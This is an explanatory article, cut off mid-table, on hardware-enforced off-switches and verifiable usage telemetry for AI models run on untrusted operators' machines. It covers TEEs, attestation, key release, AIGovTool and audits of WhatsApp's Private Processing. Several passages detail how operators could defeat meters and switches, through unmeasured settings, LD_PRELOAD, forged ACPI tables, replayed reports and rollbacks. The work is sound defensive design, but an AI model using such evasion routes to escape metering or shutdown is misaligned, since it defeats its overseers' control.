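# Hardware-Enforced Off-Switches and Verifiable Usage Telemetry for Deployed AI Models

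## Running a model on a machine its owner does not control

A hardware-enforced off-switch lets the owner of an AI model stop it from running on someone else's computer. Verifiable usage telemetry records how much the model has run, in a form the owner can check without trusting the other party. Both rely on features of the processor because whoever administers a computer can override nearly any control that exists only in software.

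Most people use large AI models through a network service. The company that owns the model keeps the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, on servers it controls, so it can count requests and turn the service off at any time. Some customers want to run the model on their own premises, to keep their data in-house or to cut network delay. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), a joint project with the startup Mithril Security, describes a simple version of this case. A custodian owns a powerful model, and an operator (the institute's word is "borrower") wants to run it on the operator's own infrastructure. The custodian does not trust the operator with the weights, so it wants technical guarantees that the operator cannot get at them, that the figures on computing use are trustworthy, and that there is an off-switch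 the operator cannot remove. The institute imagines the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries on these terms.

The partners built a working demonstration on Intel processors. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes three components: a client for end users, a server on which the operator hosts the model without access to its weights, and a server from which the custodian uploads the model, tracks its usage and can block all further use. The Future of Life Institute did not present the demonstration as ready for deployment. It was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI accelerators, and it did not yet defend against certain attacks on the hardware.

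### Why an ordinary log and an ordinary stop command fail

Suppose the custodian ships the model in the usual way, with a program that logs every request and shuts down on the custodian's command. The log is a file on the operator's disk, so the operator can delete lines from it. Signing each line helps little, because the signing key must be in the same machine's memory, where the operator can find it and use it to sign a shorter log. The stop command arrives over the network, so the operator can block it with a firewall. The operator can also patch out the few instructions that act on the command.

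These tricks all work because a computer starts up in layers. Gloria Z (2026) lists the layers in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Firmware starts the bootloader, which starts the operating system's kernel. On shared servers, a hypervisor then creates virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Applications run on top, with the fewest privileges. In a standard setup, the hypervisor manages every virtual machine's memory and can therefore read it. The operator controls all the layers below the application, so even a carefully written application cannot keep the operator out.

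Encrypting the weights on disk does not solve the problem either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that inference, the running of a trained model on new input, consists of mathematical operations such as matrix multiplication, which need the actual values of the weights and inputs. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, but they were not fast enough for large models. The weights must therefore be decrypted in memory at some point, and on an ordinary machine the operator can then copy them. The Future of Life Institute calls this trivial, and the custodian would never know. A meter or switch therefore works only if the weights stay secret, because an operator with a copy can run it on another machine and leave the original installation untouched, with its log accurate and its switch working.

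### The four parties

The custodian, the operator, and the end users, who send the prompts, all have something at stake. There may also be an outside auditor, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector. These parties' interests partly conflict.

The custodian wants to hide the weights and the model's architecture from everyone else. It also wants proof of which program handles them and how much that program has been used, and proof that the program will stop when permission ends. End users want to hide their prompts and answers from the operator and the custodian, and would like proof that nobody stores them. Their privacy is in tension with metering, which sends information out. A count of requests reveals far less than their text, but Gloria Z notes that the timing and volume of traffic can be enough to identify users.

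A commercial host mainly wants to show its customers that it cannot read their data. An operator that leases a model for its own staff or its own government is running another party's sealed program on its hardware, so it also wants assurance that the program performs only inference and metering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose keeping the weights and user data secret while letting all parties inspect the code that handles them and check that it leaks nothing.

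The auditor wants to avoid relying on any of the others and would prefer not to see the weights or prompts. Gloria Z splits the auditor's task into checking that an AI company's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the agreed policy, and that the declarations are complete. Complete declarations cover all the inference that took place, including any that someone would rather not report.

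### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and memory the machine's administrator is not meant to read or change. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology, defines a TEE by three properties: unauthorized parties cannot view data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. Unauthorized parties include system administrators and the infrastructure's owner, which distinguishes a TEE from ordinary access control.

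*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) compares a TEE to a lockbox with one opening. Someone loads a program Π into the box, an input x goes in, and the result Π(x) comes out. Nobody outside can watch or disturb the computation. The machine's owner can still read x and Π(x) as they pass through the opening, unless the parties encrypt them with keys that exist only inside the box.

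Two mechanisms separate the TEE from the rest of the machine. With memory isolation, the processor checks each memory access and blocks software outside the TEE from protected areas. Memory encryption protects data once it leaves the processor for the separate memory chips. AMD's SEV-SNP technology combines the two and gives each protected virtual machine its own encryption key (AMD, 2020). A hardware random number generator produces the key, which is held in registers that software cannot read, so a hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory gets only ciphertext.

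Encryption alone does not stop a hostile hypervisor from resetting a usage counter. The hypervisor could save the encrypted contents of the memory page that holds the counter and write them back later, returning the counter to its earlier value without decrypting anything. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and only the owner can write to the page. A further check stops the hypervisor from pointing the virtual machine at a different page without the virtual machine detecting it. AMD's design rule is that a virtual machine reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. This rule covers memory in use, but not files that the program saved to the operator's disk.

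#### Measurement and remote attestation

The custodian, who may be on another continent, needs evidence of which program the operator is running and whether it really runs in a TEE. The evidence starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and settings that the TEE loads at launch. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the input changes. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor computes the measurement from the initial memory pages and their positions. If the operator removes the meter from the program, the modified program will therefore have a different measurement.

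A hash alone proves little because anyone can copy it, so the hardware has to sign it. The manufacturer fixes a secret in each chip. In AMD's design, the chip derives a signing key from that secret and its firmware's version numbers, so old firmware with a known flaw cannot produce a newer version's key. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the corresponding public key, and a short chain links this certificate to the manufacturer's published root certificate. Gloria Z remarks that without that chain, a verifier learns only that some key signed the hash. The secret in the chip and the circuitry around it form the root of trust, on which every later check depends.

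Remote attestation puts these pieces to use. In outline it runs as follows:

1. The custodian sends a nonce *n*, a random value that it will use only once.
2. The program in the TEE creates a fresh key pair, keeps the private half inside, and passes the hardware the value *d* = H(*pk*, *n*), a hash of its public key *pk* and the nonce.
3. The hardware returns a signed report (*m*, *v*, *d*), in which *m* is the measurement and *v* the firmware version.
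4. The custodian checks the signature and the certificate chain, then checks that *v* is up to date, that *m* matches the program it approved, and that *d* matches the nonce and the public key.

If every check passes, the custodian knows that the approved program started on a genuine chip, that the report is not a replay of an old one, and that only this program can read messages encrypted to *pk*. The custodian can then send the program secrets, most importantly the key that decrypts the weights (attested key release). Without these checks, most of the benefit is lost. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) does not count a protected virtual machine without attestation as confidential computing, because sensitive data could then be sent to a machine with the protection turned off.

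The measurement mainly describes the state at launch, so it does not change if an attacker later breaks into the program through a bug. It also covers only what the designer chose to include. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, auditing a protected AI service for WhatsApp, found this to be a major source of vulnerabilities, because feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments can change what a program does without changing its hash. If the setting that turns off a meter's reporting were outside the measurement, the operator could disable the meter and still pass attestation. A matching hash also doesn't show that the program counts correctly, so somebody has to check that by reading the code.

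### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and accelerators

TEEs vary in size. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which the Mithril demonstration used, protects part of a single program in a small TEE called an enclave. The developer puts the sensitive part of the application inside the enclave and leaves the code that accesses the disk and network outside. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers the small amount of code to review the advantage of this design (*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, 2025). The drawbacks are that developers must rewrite their applications, and that SGX handles large amounts of data slowly and does not support accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs). Developers often avoid the rewriting by putting a whole application into the enclave with a compatibility layer, but the enclave then no longer contains only a small amount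 of code.

A confidential virtual machine, such as one built with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP, protects everything inside it, including the operating system. Existing software runs without changes, and by 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium described this as the most common form of trusted execution environment. However, it puts much more code inside the protected environment. A measurement of the virtual machine's image may not cover applications that start later, and a remote login, if the image allows one, lets an administrator make unmeasured changes to the running system. The consortium's strictest level therefore requires a purpose-built image that measures the application, runs little else and has no login. That level also restricts logging and telemetry, because any outgoing message might contain secrets. A usage meter needs an exception, which should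 be as narrow as possible.

ANSSI found that customers on dedicated hardware could verify the whole startup sequence of a confidential virtual machine, but customers of cloud providers could not, because the provider supplies the first code that runs in it. A custodian that supplies the complete image for the operator's own servers can in principle verify the whole sequence, though only with considerable expertise.

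Neither kind of TEE can protect a large model by itself, because the computation happens on accelerators with their own memory. NVIDIA's GPUs from the Hopper generation on, such as the H100, have a protected mode with its own chip key and attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to use it. The weights can stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, or a TEE on the main processor can decrypt them and re-encrypt them before sending them on. If an accelerator has no such mode, the main processor can reserve it for one TEE, but data then crosses the connection unencrypted, and the two organisations do not consider that fully secure. They also do not cover the links between accelerators, which the largest models need because they do not fit on one device. For metering, this means the custodian must check the attestations of the processor and every accelerator before it can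 say where its weights are.

### What the host still controls

Even with a flawless TEE, the operator can cut the electricity and decide whether to start the program, how much processor time to give it and when to pause it. AMD states that the hypervisor can terminate a protected virtual machine at any time, or choose never to run it. This is deliberate, since a cloud company could not manage its servers if it could not stop a customer's programs. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compared the threat models of four commercial designs, from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM, and listed denial of service against the protected machine as out of scope for all four. Singh (2021), in *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP*, told developers that the hypervisor keeps control of resource allocation and scheduling.

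The operator also controls a protected program's access to the network and the disk, which goes through the host. On AMD's design, this traffic passes through shared, unencrypted memory. The program can encrypt and sign what it sends so that the operator can't read or forge it, but the operator can still delay or discard messages. When the program requests a file it saved earlier, the operator can return an older version whose signature is still valid (a rollback).

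The operator of a leased model possesses the machine, so it can attempt physical attacks, which chip makers largely exclude from their security promises. A TEE's guarantees therefore hold only to the extent that the hardware withstands attacks by its owner. ANSSI advises against relying on TEEs where the host may be actively hostile.

Within that limit, a TEE can prevent a program from running in altered form but cannot keep it running. This suits an off-switch, because an operator outside the sealed program can only slow it, withhold messages from it or stop it, and the custodian wants the switch to stop it. Under the usual design, a program runs until it receives a stop command, so the operator can keep it running by blocking the command. The custodian only has to make the program run solely while it keeps receiving fresh permission. The program then fails closed, meaning that it stops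 when permission is missing, including when the operator cuts the network connection.

Usage reporting depends on the operator, who controls whether the signed records of how much inference took place leave the machine. If no records arrive, the custodian cannot tell whether the machine was idle or the operator discarded them. The remedy is to link the meter to the off-switch, so that permission to run the model is renewed only if the records arrive. The operator can then hide only the use that takes place before the current permission expires.

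The auditor's position is harder because the auditor cares about more than one model. An attestation describes one protected machine, and Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second one beside it, with a different model and no monitoring. The custodian can keep its own weights off that second machine by withholding the key, but an auditor who wants to know everything a data centre does has no equivalent control. Even a small share of unreported computation can matter. In Gloria Z's example, 10,000 GPUs perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each. If one percent of that capacity is left out of the reports, it performs 10<sup>17</sup> unreported operations per second. In a little under four months, the total reaches 10<sup>24</sup>, the strict threshold in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

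## Releasing the weights only to code that contains the meter and the switch

A custodian could try to build the permission check into the model's own software. *OML* (Cheng, Contente et al., 2024) analyses the simplest version, a wrapper around a model *M* that takes an input *x* and a permission token *p*. The wrapper returns *M*(*x*) if *p* is a valid signature by the model's owner on a hash of *x*, and otherwise returns nothing. The operator can't forge the signature, but anyone who can read the wrapped model can find the branch that checks it, delete that branch and recover *M*.

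Cheng and colleagues look for ways to build the check into the model's computation so that removing it would ruin the model. They prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of program scrambling, exists for the model. The scheme they built, OML 1.0, instead relies on fingerprints hidden in the model and on financial penalties, which take effect after a breach.

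A TEE makes the simple wrapper usable again. The custodian delivers the weights encrypted and gives the key only to a TEE whose measurement matches an approved program containing the meter and the switch. The operator can still delete both from its copy of the program, but the edited program has a different measurement, so the custodian's key server withholds the key and the operator cannot decrypt the weights.

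The idea is older than today's large language models. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) proposed "guarded offline deployment" for companies that sold access to a model by the query. The model would run on the customer's side, so the customer's data would stay there, and the seller would keep the same control as if the model ran on its own server. *MLCapsule* also added defences against attacks that use the model's answers, such as training a copy on them. Isolating the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) does not stop these attacks, because the TEE has to release the answers to the customer.

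Cheng and colleagues give a rough measure of that risk. Suppose an attacker collects *N* random inputs with their authorised answers, and

*N* ≥ *C* · (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²,

where *d* measures the complexity of the family of models and *C* is a constant. The attacker can then fit a copy whose average squared error is at most *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The result assumes that the attacker knows the right family of models and can find the best fit within it, which is a lot to assume for a large model. Still, it gives the custodian a second reason to cap the number of queries.

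### The handshake, from encrypted file to running model

The approved program must not contain the weights or any other secret, because the operator has the program image and can inspect its contents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a generic loader that receives, decrypts and runs a model. One loader can serve many models, so its measurement rarely has to change.

Before anything runs, the custodian builds the image, records its measurement and encrypts the weights with a key *K*. It places *K* in a key server together with a release policy, which lists the acceptable measurements, firmware versions and hardware settings. The rest of the procedure extends the attestation exchange described earlier. In outline, following NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic:

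1. The operator starts the image in a TEE and copies the encrypted weights onto the machine.
2. The verifier, which works for the key server, sends a fresh nonce *n*.
3. The program in the TEE answers with a hardware-signed report, tied as before to *n* and to a fresh public key *pk*. If the machine has GPUs, the program collects their signed reports too.
4. The verifier compares all of this with the policy. NVIDIA's verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state.
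5. The key server encrypts *K* with *pk* and sends it to the program.
6. The program recovers *K* with its private key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts to accept requests.

When the weight files are large, it is worth encrypting them with one key and then encrypting ("wrapping") that key with a second one, which never leaves the key server. The program sends the wrapped key to the server, which unwraps it if the attestation passes. The custodian can then store hundreds of gigabytes of ciphertext on any cheap disk and needs to guard only a few bytes.

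An operator might try to get around the exchange by running an approved copy of the program alongside a modified one and presenting the approved copy's report as the modified copy's. The report contains the approved copy's public key, so the key server encrypts *K* with that key and the modified copy cannot decrypt it.

#### Who runs the key server

The key server may be the weakest point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it. A cloud provider's built-in key service is the most convenient, and some already support attestation reports, but an intruder who takes over the custodian's cloud account can edit the policy and obtain the key. A server on the custodian's own machine removes that risk, but the custodian must then write its own attestation checks, which are easy to get wrong. The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves protected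 memory. The think tank RAND effectively requires this for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

The third arrangement weakens the off-switch because the key is stored on the operator's machine. The custodian can't stop a restart by withholding the key, so it must rely entirely on the switch in the program. If the custodian controls a key server instead, it can approve or refuse each start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of an especially risky model could keep the key server offline and connect it only when an approved service needs to decrypt the weights. They propose this to protect the weights from theft, but it also means that an operator who reboots the machine must ask before the model will run again.

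#### Matching the program to its source code

The custodian built the sealed program, but the operator knows only its hash and will want to be sure that the program doesn't also copy the operator's data. Even after reading the source code, the operator must establish that the binary came from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to do this. With a reproducible build, each party compiles the source independently and compares the results byte for byte. If the build isn't reproducible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or both parties can adopt a binary that a third party has built and vouched for. Reproducibility has to cover every stage, including the packaging of the final image, because one unpinned library or timestamp is enough to change the hash.

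### AIGovTool, the 2023 proof of concept

Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute named their demonstration AIGovTool. Its client, enclave server and custodian server work together in nine steps, of which the last three apply only when needed:

1. The custodian ships the enclave server to the operator.
2. The custodian starts its own server and sets a budget, the number of requests the end user may make at first.
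3. The operator starts the enclave, which holds no model yet. It contacts the custodian's server and proves its identity through "attested TLS", an encrypted connection that includes an attestation.
4. The custodian's server sends the model over that connection.
5. An end user sends a query to the enclave.
6. The enclave verifies that the user is within budget, runs the model and returns the result.
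7. If the user has reached the limit, the enclave asks the custodian's server for a larger budget.
8. The custodian approves or refuses.
9. The custodian can shut down its server at any time, after which all further queries fail.

AIGovTool sends the whole model over the attested connection instead of sending a key for weights already on the operator's disk. Either way, only the attested enclave can decrypt the weights, but AIGovTool's custodian has to transmit the full model at each start. This was easy in the demonstration, which ran COVIDNet, a small neural network that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, in an SGX enclave on a third-generation Intel Xeon processor. Mithril Security showed that a user who had used up the query budget could make no more queries until the custodian granted more, and that when the custodian shut down its server, the enclave refused every request.

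#### How fast the switch acts

Mithril Security describes the budget check in two conflicting ways. In its account of the demonstration, the enclave checks with the custodian's server before each inference. In the nine steps, the enclave seems to do the check itself and contact the custodian only when the budget has run out.

This difference determines how quickly the custodian can stop the model. If the enclave requires the custodian's approval before each inference, shutting down the custodian's server blocks the next request. If the enclave keeps its own budget, it could keep running after the shutdown until the budget runs out, which takes *b*/*r* hours with *b* requests left and *r* requests made per hour. A user with 10,000 requests left who makes 100 an hour could continue for about four days.

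The behaviour Mithril Security reports makes the first reading, a check on every request, more likely. In the demonstration, the enclave refuses requests as soon as the server is down, and in the ninth step further queries fail, with no exception for unspent budget. The company also advertises that the off-switch takes effect immediately. However, the published description does not resolve the contradiction.

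Checking every request with the custodian causes problems that matter little in a demonstration but are serious in deployment. Each answer waits for a message to reach the custodian and return, and the model goes down whenever the custodian's server or the connection does. The custodian also learns the time of every request. A local budget avoids these problems, but the switch takes longer to act and the operator has a counter to attack.

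#### What the auditors had looked at

Mithril Security built AIGovTool on BlindAI, its open-source server for running models in SGX enclaves. The security firm Quarkslab had audited BlindAI in 2023 and reported one low-severity finding and seven informational ones, none of which it judged exploitable (Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi, 2023). The low-severity finding was that someone could exhaust the enclave's memory by uploading several models. Among the informational findings, the host program used a nonce fixed at 0 when it asked Intel's signing enclave for an attestation, and some of the software libraries had no active maintainer.

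The auditors also noted that BlindAI's enclaves carried no developer signature. Mithril Security (2023) responded by signing them with a dummy key. Such a signature identifies nobody, so a custodian has to check the measurement of the code. The company also decided that the enclave should keep no data after it shuts down. This helps confidentiality, but a usage count held only in the enclave would be lost at shutdown.

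Mithril Security replied in May 2023. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the company created the AIGovTool repository that July, so the audit didn't cover the budget or the off-switch. The index shows no change to the code between 30 November 2023, when the Future of Life Institute announced the project, and the index's last check in April 2025. Mithril Security has stopped maintaining BlindAI. AIGovTool remained a demonstration, with its limits in speed and hardware security unresolved.

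### Extending the chain to GPUs

A large language model needs GPUs, which must join the protected environment before any weights reach them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that an NVIDIA GPU's protected mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, such as one based on Intel TDX or AMD SEV.

The processor normally stops every device, including the GPU, from reading a confidential virtual machine's private memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how data still reaches the GPU. When the virtual machine starts, the GPU driver inside it and the firmware on the GPU negotiate a shared session key. The driver then encrypts data and places it in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that anyone on the machine can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it in its own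 protected memory. Each message carries an authentication tag that reveals tampering, and both ends count messages, so a replayed one fails to decrypt. Newer processors and GPUs can encrypt the connection directly and skip the extra copying.

The custodian has to know that both the processor and the GPU are genuine. If it checked only the processor's report, the operator could attach an unprotected GPU and read the weights there. Checking only the GPU's report would leave the software that feeds the GPU unverified. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a combined check. An agent in the virtual machine gathers signed evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to a key broker. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with known-good values and may delegate parts of this check to the chip makers' own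 online services, such as NVIDIA's for the GPU. If the evidence passes, the broker issues a token, which the agent exchanges for the key.

The virtual machine can also check the GPU. Meta does this in Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, in confidential virtual machines so that Meta cannot read the messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the virtual machine fetches the GPU's signed report while booting, compares it with reference values from NVIDIA, and shuts down if anything differs. The code for this check is part of the measurement, so a remote verifier who approves the measurement knows that the virtual machine will shut down if the GPU fails the check.

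Restricting the weights to code that contains the meter and the switch works only if someone implements the attestation check. Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Processing system before its launch, and one of its high-severity findings was that the servers running the language models did not verify the GPU's attestation at all (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025).

#### NVIDIA's design for models on customers' machines

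By 2026, the arrangement that AIGovTool had mocked up with a small classifier was a documented product pattern. NVIDIA has a reference design, last updated in June 2026, for running proprietary models in confidential virtual machines on customers' own servers. It is written for makers of proprietary and frontier models whose customers want to keep their data in-house. The model provider (the custodian) delivers encrypted weights, and a key service releases the decryption key after attestation. The provider doesn't see the customer's inputs or outputs.

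NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides responsibility among four parties. The model provider owns the contents of the virtual machine's image and the policy for releasing the key. The platform operator runs the hardware and has no access to the decrypted weights. The customer who owns the data decides who may use the service, what may leave it and what the logs may contain. A separate key-release authority holds the reference values and applies the provider's policy.

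NVIDIA's purpose differs from a custodian's, however. It offers the design partly to make customers less dependent on metered access, and it gives the model provider no access to operational logs. The provider could still include a meter and a switch, because it writes the image. But the meter's reports would have to leave the customer's network, and the customer controls what leaves it. NVIDIA expects the parties to agree in advance on permitted network paths and logging rules, and a metering clause would belong in that agreement.

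In NVIDIA's flow, the provider loads the keys and the policy into an on-premises key management system. If the customer's administrators run that system, they could alter the policy. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that the design doesn't cover, along with physical attack. A custodian that distrusts the operator would want to run the system itself or have a third party run it.

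Attestation in these systems also typically happens only once, at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Once the program has the key, the custodian cannot take it back by changing the policy, so only code already inside the TEE can stop a running model.

#### The cost in speed

Protection used to be known for slowing models down, and it did so in AIGovTool. The slowdown was much smaller in NVIDIA's 2026 measurements on its HGX B300 servers. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, with and without protection, under loads of 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Protection lowered throughput by between 1.0 and 7.5 percent. For prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the loss averaged 4.9 percent over the seven load levels. With prompts eight times as long,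 it averaged 2.8 percent.

NVIDIA attributes most of the loss to encrypting each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU, so many small pieces of work are slowed more than a few large ones. A second cause is that encrypted transfers between the processor and GPU are slower. These are NVIDIA's own figures, from tuned software. They exclude startup, because they were measured in steady operation, and any slowdown from virtualisation itself, because both runs used a virtual machine. They are still good enough to refute the objection that protected inference is too slow for large models.

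#### Many GPUs at once

In August 2025, the full mode of NVIDIA's GPU protection worked with only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA (2025) listed this restriction in its driver release notes and called it temporary, but some sources still repeat it as current. The company's white paper, also revised in August 2025, already described eight protected GPUs working together on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, because the hardware supported this before the drivers did.

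The restriction no longer applies. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software list the B200, a Blackwell GPU, as supported both alone and in groups. A user confirms in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that a system with eight B200s works on a later driver.

| Mode | GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | Traffic between GPUs |
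|---|---|---|
| Hopper, full protected mode | 1 | None |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 1, or up to 8 | Encrypted |

Protected PCIe, a compromise for the older Hopper generation, places all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one virtual machine. Attestation covers the GPUs and the switches, but data crosses the links between the GPUs unencrypted, so someone with the right equipment on those links could in principle read it. Meta, which uses Hopper GPUs, accepts this risk for now because the links are very fast and nobody sells a device that can tap them.

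Protecting a group of GPUs requires every GPU on the host to be in protected mode and assigned to a single virtual machine. This also helps a custodian, because the operator can't use another GPU in the same server for something else while the metered virtual machine is running, though it may own other servers. Models too large for eight GPUs need protection that covers more of them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises this for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which treats a whole rack as one system.

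### Settings and files that escape the hash

As mentioned earlier, a setting outside the measurement may disable the switch, so the argument that the switch cannot be removed is incomplete. A sound design therefore has to account for everything that can influence the program, including what it loads after launch.

Meta's system shows how to extend a single hash over many layers. AMD's security processor computes a launch measurement

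*m* = H(firmware, kernel, kernel command line, initial file system).

The initial file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before continuing. The main file system contains an agent that checks each application package against an expected hash in the same way. Changing any layer therefore either changes *m* or causes the layer below to stop.

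Some files, such as new versions of the language model, change too often to have their hashes fixed in advance. The agent collects proofs that Meta entered each of these files in a public log kept by Cloudflare. It puts the proofs into a bundle *B*, and the hardware signs a report that contains both H(*pk*) and H(*B*). A client can thus see which files the virtual machine loaded after it started, even though *m* does not cover them.

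Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in an earlier version of this chain. Its write-up, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), details four of them, all rated high severity, and each has a close counterpart in a leased model.

The first concerned environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. The system loaded them from a file after taking the measurement. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD loads an extra library into a program, and the library's functions can replace the originals. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to run hostile code inside the TEE while attestation still passed. An operator could replace the function that adds to the usage count with one that does nothing in the same way. Meta now restricts which characters the variables may contain and checks explicitly for dangerous variables.

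The second vulnerability was in the ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The host supplies these tables, and the measurement did not include them. A hostile hypervisor could have described an invented device with access to protected memory, and the virtual machine would have granted that access. An attacker could use the same method to steal a leased model's weights and run them where the off-switch has no effect. Meta replaced its bootloader with one that verifies the tables, so tampering now changes the measurement.

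The third hole was a missing nonce. The server's attestation report contained no random value from the client, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once and stole its report and keys could have reused them indefinitely. If a custodian's key server had the same flaw, the attacker could use them to obtain every future version of the model. Meta now puts a random value from each new connection into the report. The fourth hole, an unverified firmware version, is covered below with old software.

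Trail of Bits concludes from this that anything the TEE loads must either be part of the measured startup or be treated as potentially hostile. For a leased model, the size of the budget and the option to turn off reporting must therefore be inside the measurement or come from the custodian over an authenticated channel. The operator can still set the custodian's network address, provided that the measured program accepts only a server that holds the custodian's private key. If the operator enters a false address, the server there can't grant permission.

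The operator also has reason to distrust the file that holds the weights. Trail of Bits noted, as an informational finding, that Meta's model servers stored models as "pickle" files, a Python format that can execute hidden code when loaded. The operator cannot inspect encrypted weights, so if they arrive in such a format, the custodian could include new program code that the operator's review of the loader would miss. Using a format that can hold only numbers prevents this.

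The audit produced 28 findings, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four, and it chose to leave eight minor ones open. Trail of Bits considers the findings implementation errors that other teams are likely to repeat. It thinks many would have been caught by negative testing, in which engineers feed a system bad inputs and confirm that it refuses them. For a leased model, that would mean starting the image with altered settings, fake devices, old reports and a missing GPU check, and confirming each time that the key server withholds the key or the program stops.

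One high-severity finding, that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's virtual machine images and get the same hash, remains only partly solved. Trail of Bits wrote in 2026 that full reproducibility was still a challenge. If a company with Meta's resources struggles with this, an operator should not assume it can check a custodian's assurance about its image on request.

### Refusing retired versions

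Code can turn out to have a flaw after its measurement has been approved. Suppose researchers discover that version 5 of the metering program lets an operator skip the counter. The custodian publishes version 6, but the operator has kept a copy of version 5, and its hash still matches the approved measurement. The chip's firmware has the same problem, because old versions may contain flaws that let an attacker extract keys.

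To block an old version of the program, the custodian can remove its measurement from the key server's policy. The operator can still start version 5, but that version will get no key. For firmware, the policy sets a minimum version. In Trail of Bits' fourth example, WhatsApp's software checked the firmware version but took the number from the attestation report, which the firmware helps to write, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer number. The reliable source is AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key, because that key depends on the firmware version and AMD includes the version number in the certificate it signs. Meta now compares the number in the report with the one in the certificate and enforces a minimum version fixed in the WhatsApp application.

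Meta has a harder task than a custodian with one key server, because millions of phones act as verifiers and cannot all consult a central policy at every moment. The October 2026 revision of its white paper describes several remedies:

- Approvals expire. Meta releases the base image weekly, and each approval lasts for a matter of weeks. For language models it lasts for months.
- A revocation list names versions that Meta has withdrawn early. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and the signature on each expires after 24 hours, so a host that holds back the latest list gains a day at most.
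- Client and server each bring their own minimum firmware version and clock reading, and the server applies the higher of each when it checks other machines.

Expiry dates need a clock that the host cannot turn back. AMD's chips provide a counter of elapsed time that the hypervisor cannot influence, and Meta's virtual machines set it at startup from an authenticated time server. Trail of Bits noted in the original audit that approvals never expired, so this part of the system is fairly new.

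The custodian can also tie the key to particular chips. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp would accept any genuine AMD processor, including one in an attacker's laboratory. Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. A custodian who leases a model to one ministry or company could list the chips in that customer's data centre and release the key only to those. The custodian could then also trace each usage record to the machine that produced it.

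These refusals take effect only when a program requests the key. Meta reboots its virtual machines regularly, so outdated ones soon disappear. But an operator who prefers the flawed version 5 has reason to leave it running, and the custodian can retire that copy only if the program must repeatedly get a new attestation.

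## Counting inference inside the protected environment

Once an approved program holds the weights, the custodian's knowledge of their use depends on what that program counts. AIGovTool, the 2023 demonstration, counted requests. That was adequate for a network that classifies chest X-rays, because every image takes about the same amount of computation. A language model, however, may use a few hundred tokens on one request and several hundred thousand on the next. Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues (2019) argue in *AccTEE* that counting finished tasks works only when the tasks use similar amounts of resources.

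### Where each counter sits

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a protocol for checking the bills of language-model services. Its account of a single call is a good guide to the places where a server can count usage.

The front end accepts the request, the server puts the messages into a standard form, and a tokenizer turns the text into tokens. Before running the model, the server checks the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for each token it has read. If the new request opens with the same text as an earlier one, such as a long set of standing instructions, the server can reuse the stored results for that part. The model processes the rest of the input in a stage called prefill, then generates new tokens one at a time. In a reasoning model, many of these tokens are working notes that the user never sees.

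| Unit | Where the counter sits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Front end, on acceptance | The size of each request |
| Input tokens | After the tokenizer | Whether the model processed them or reused stored results |
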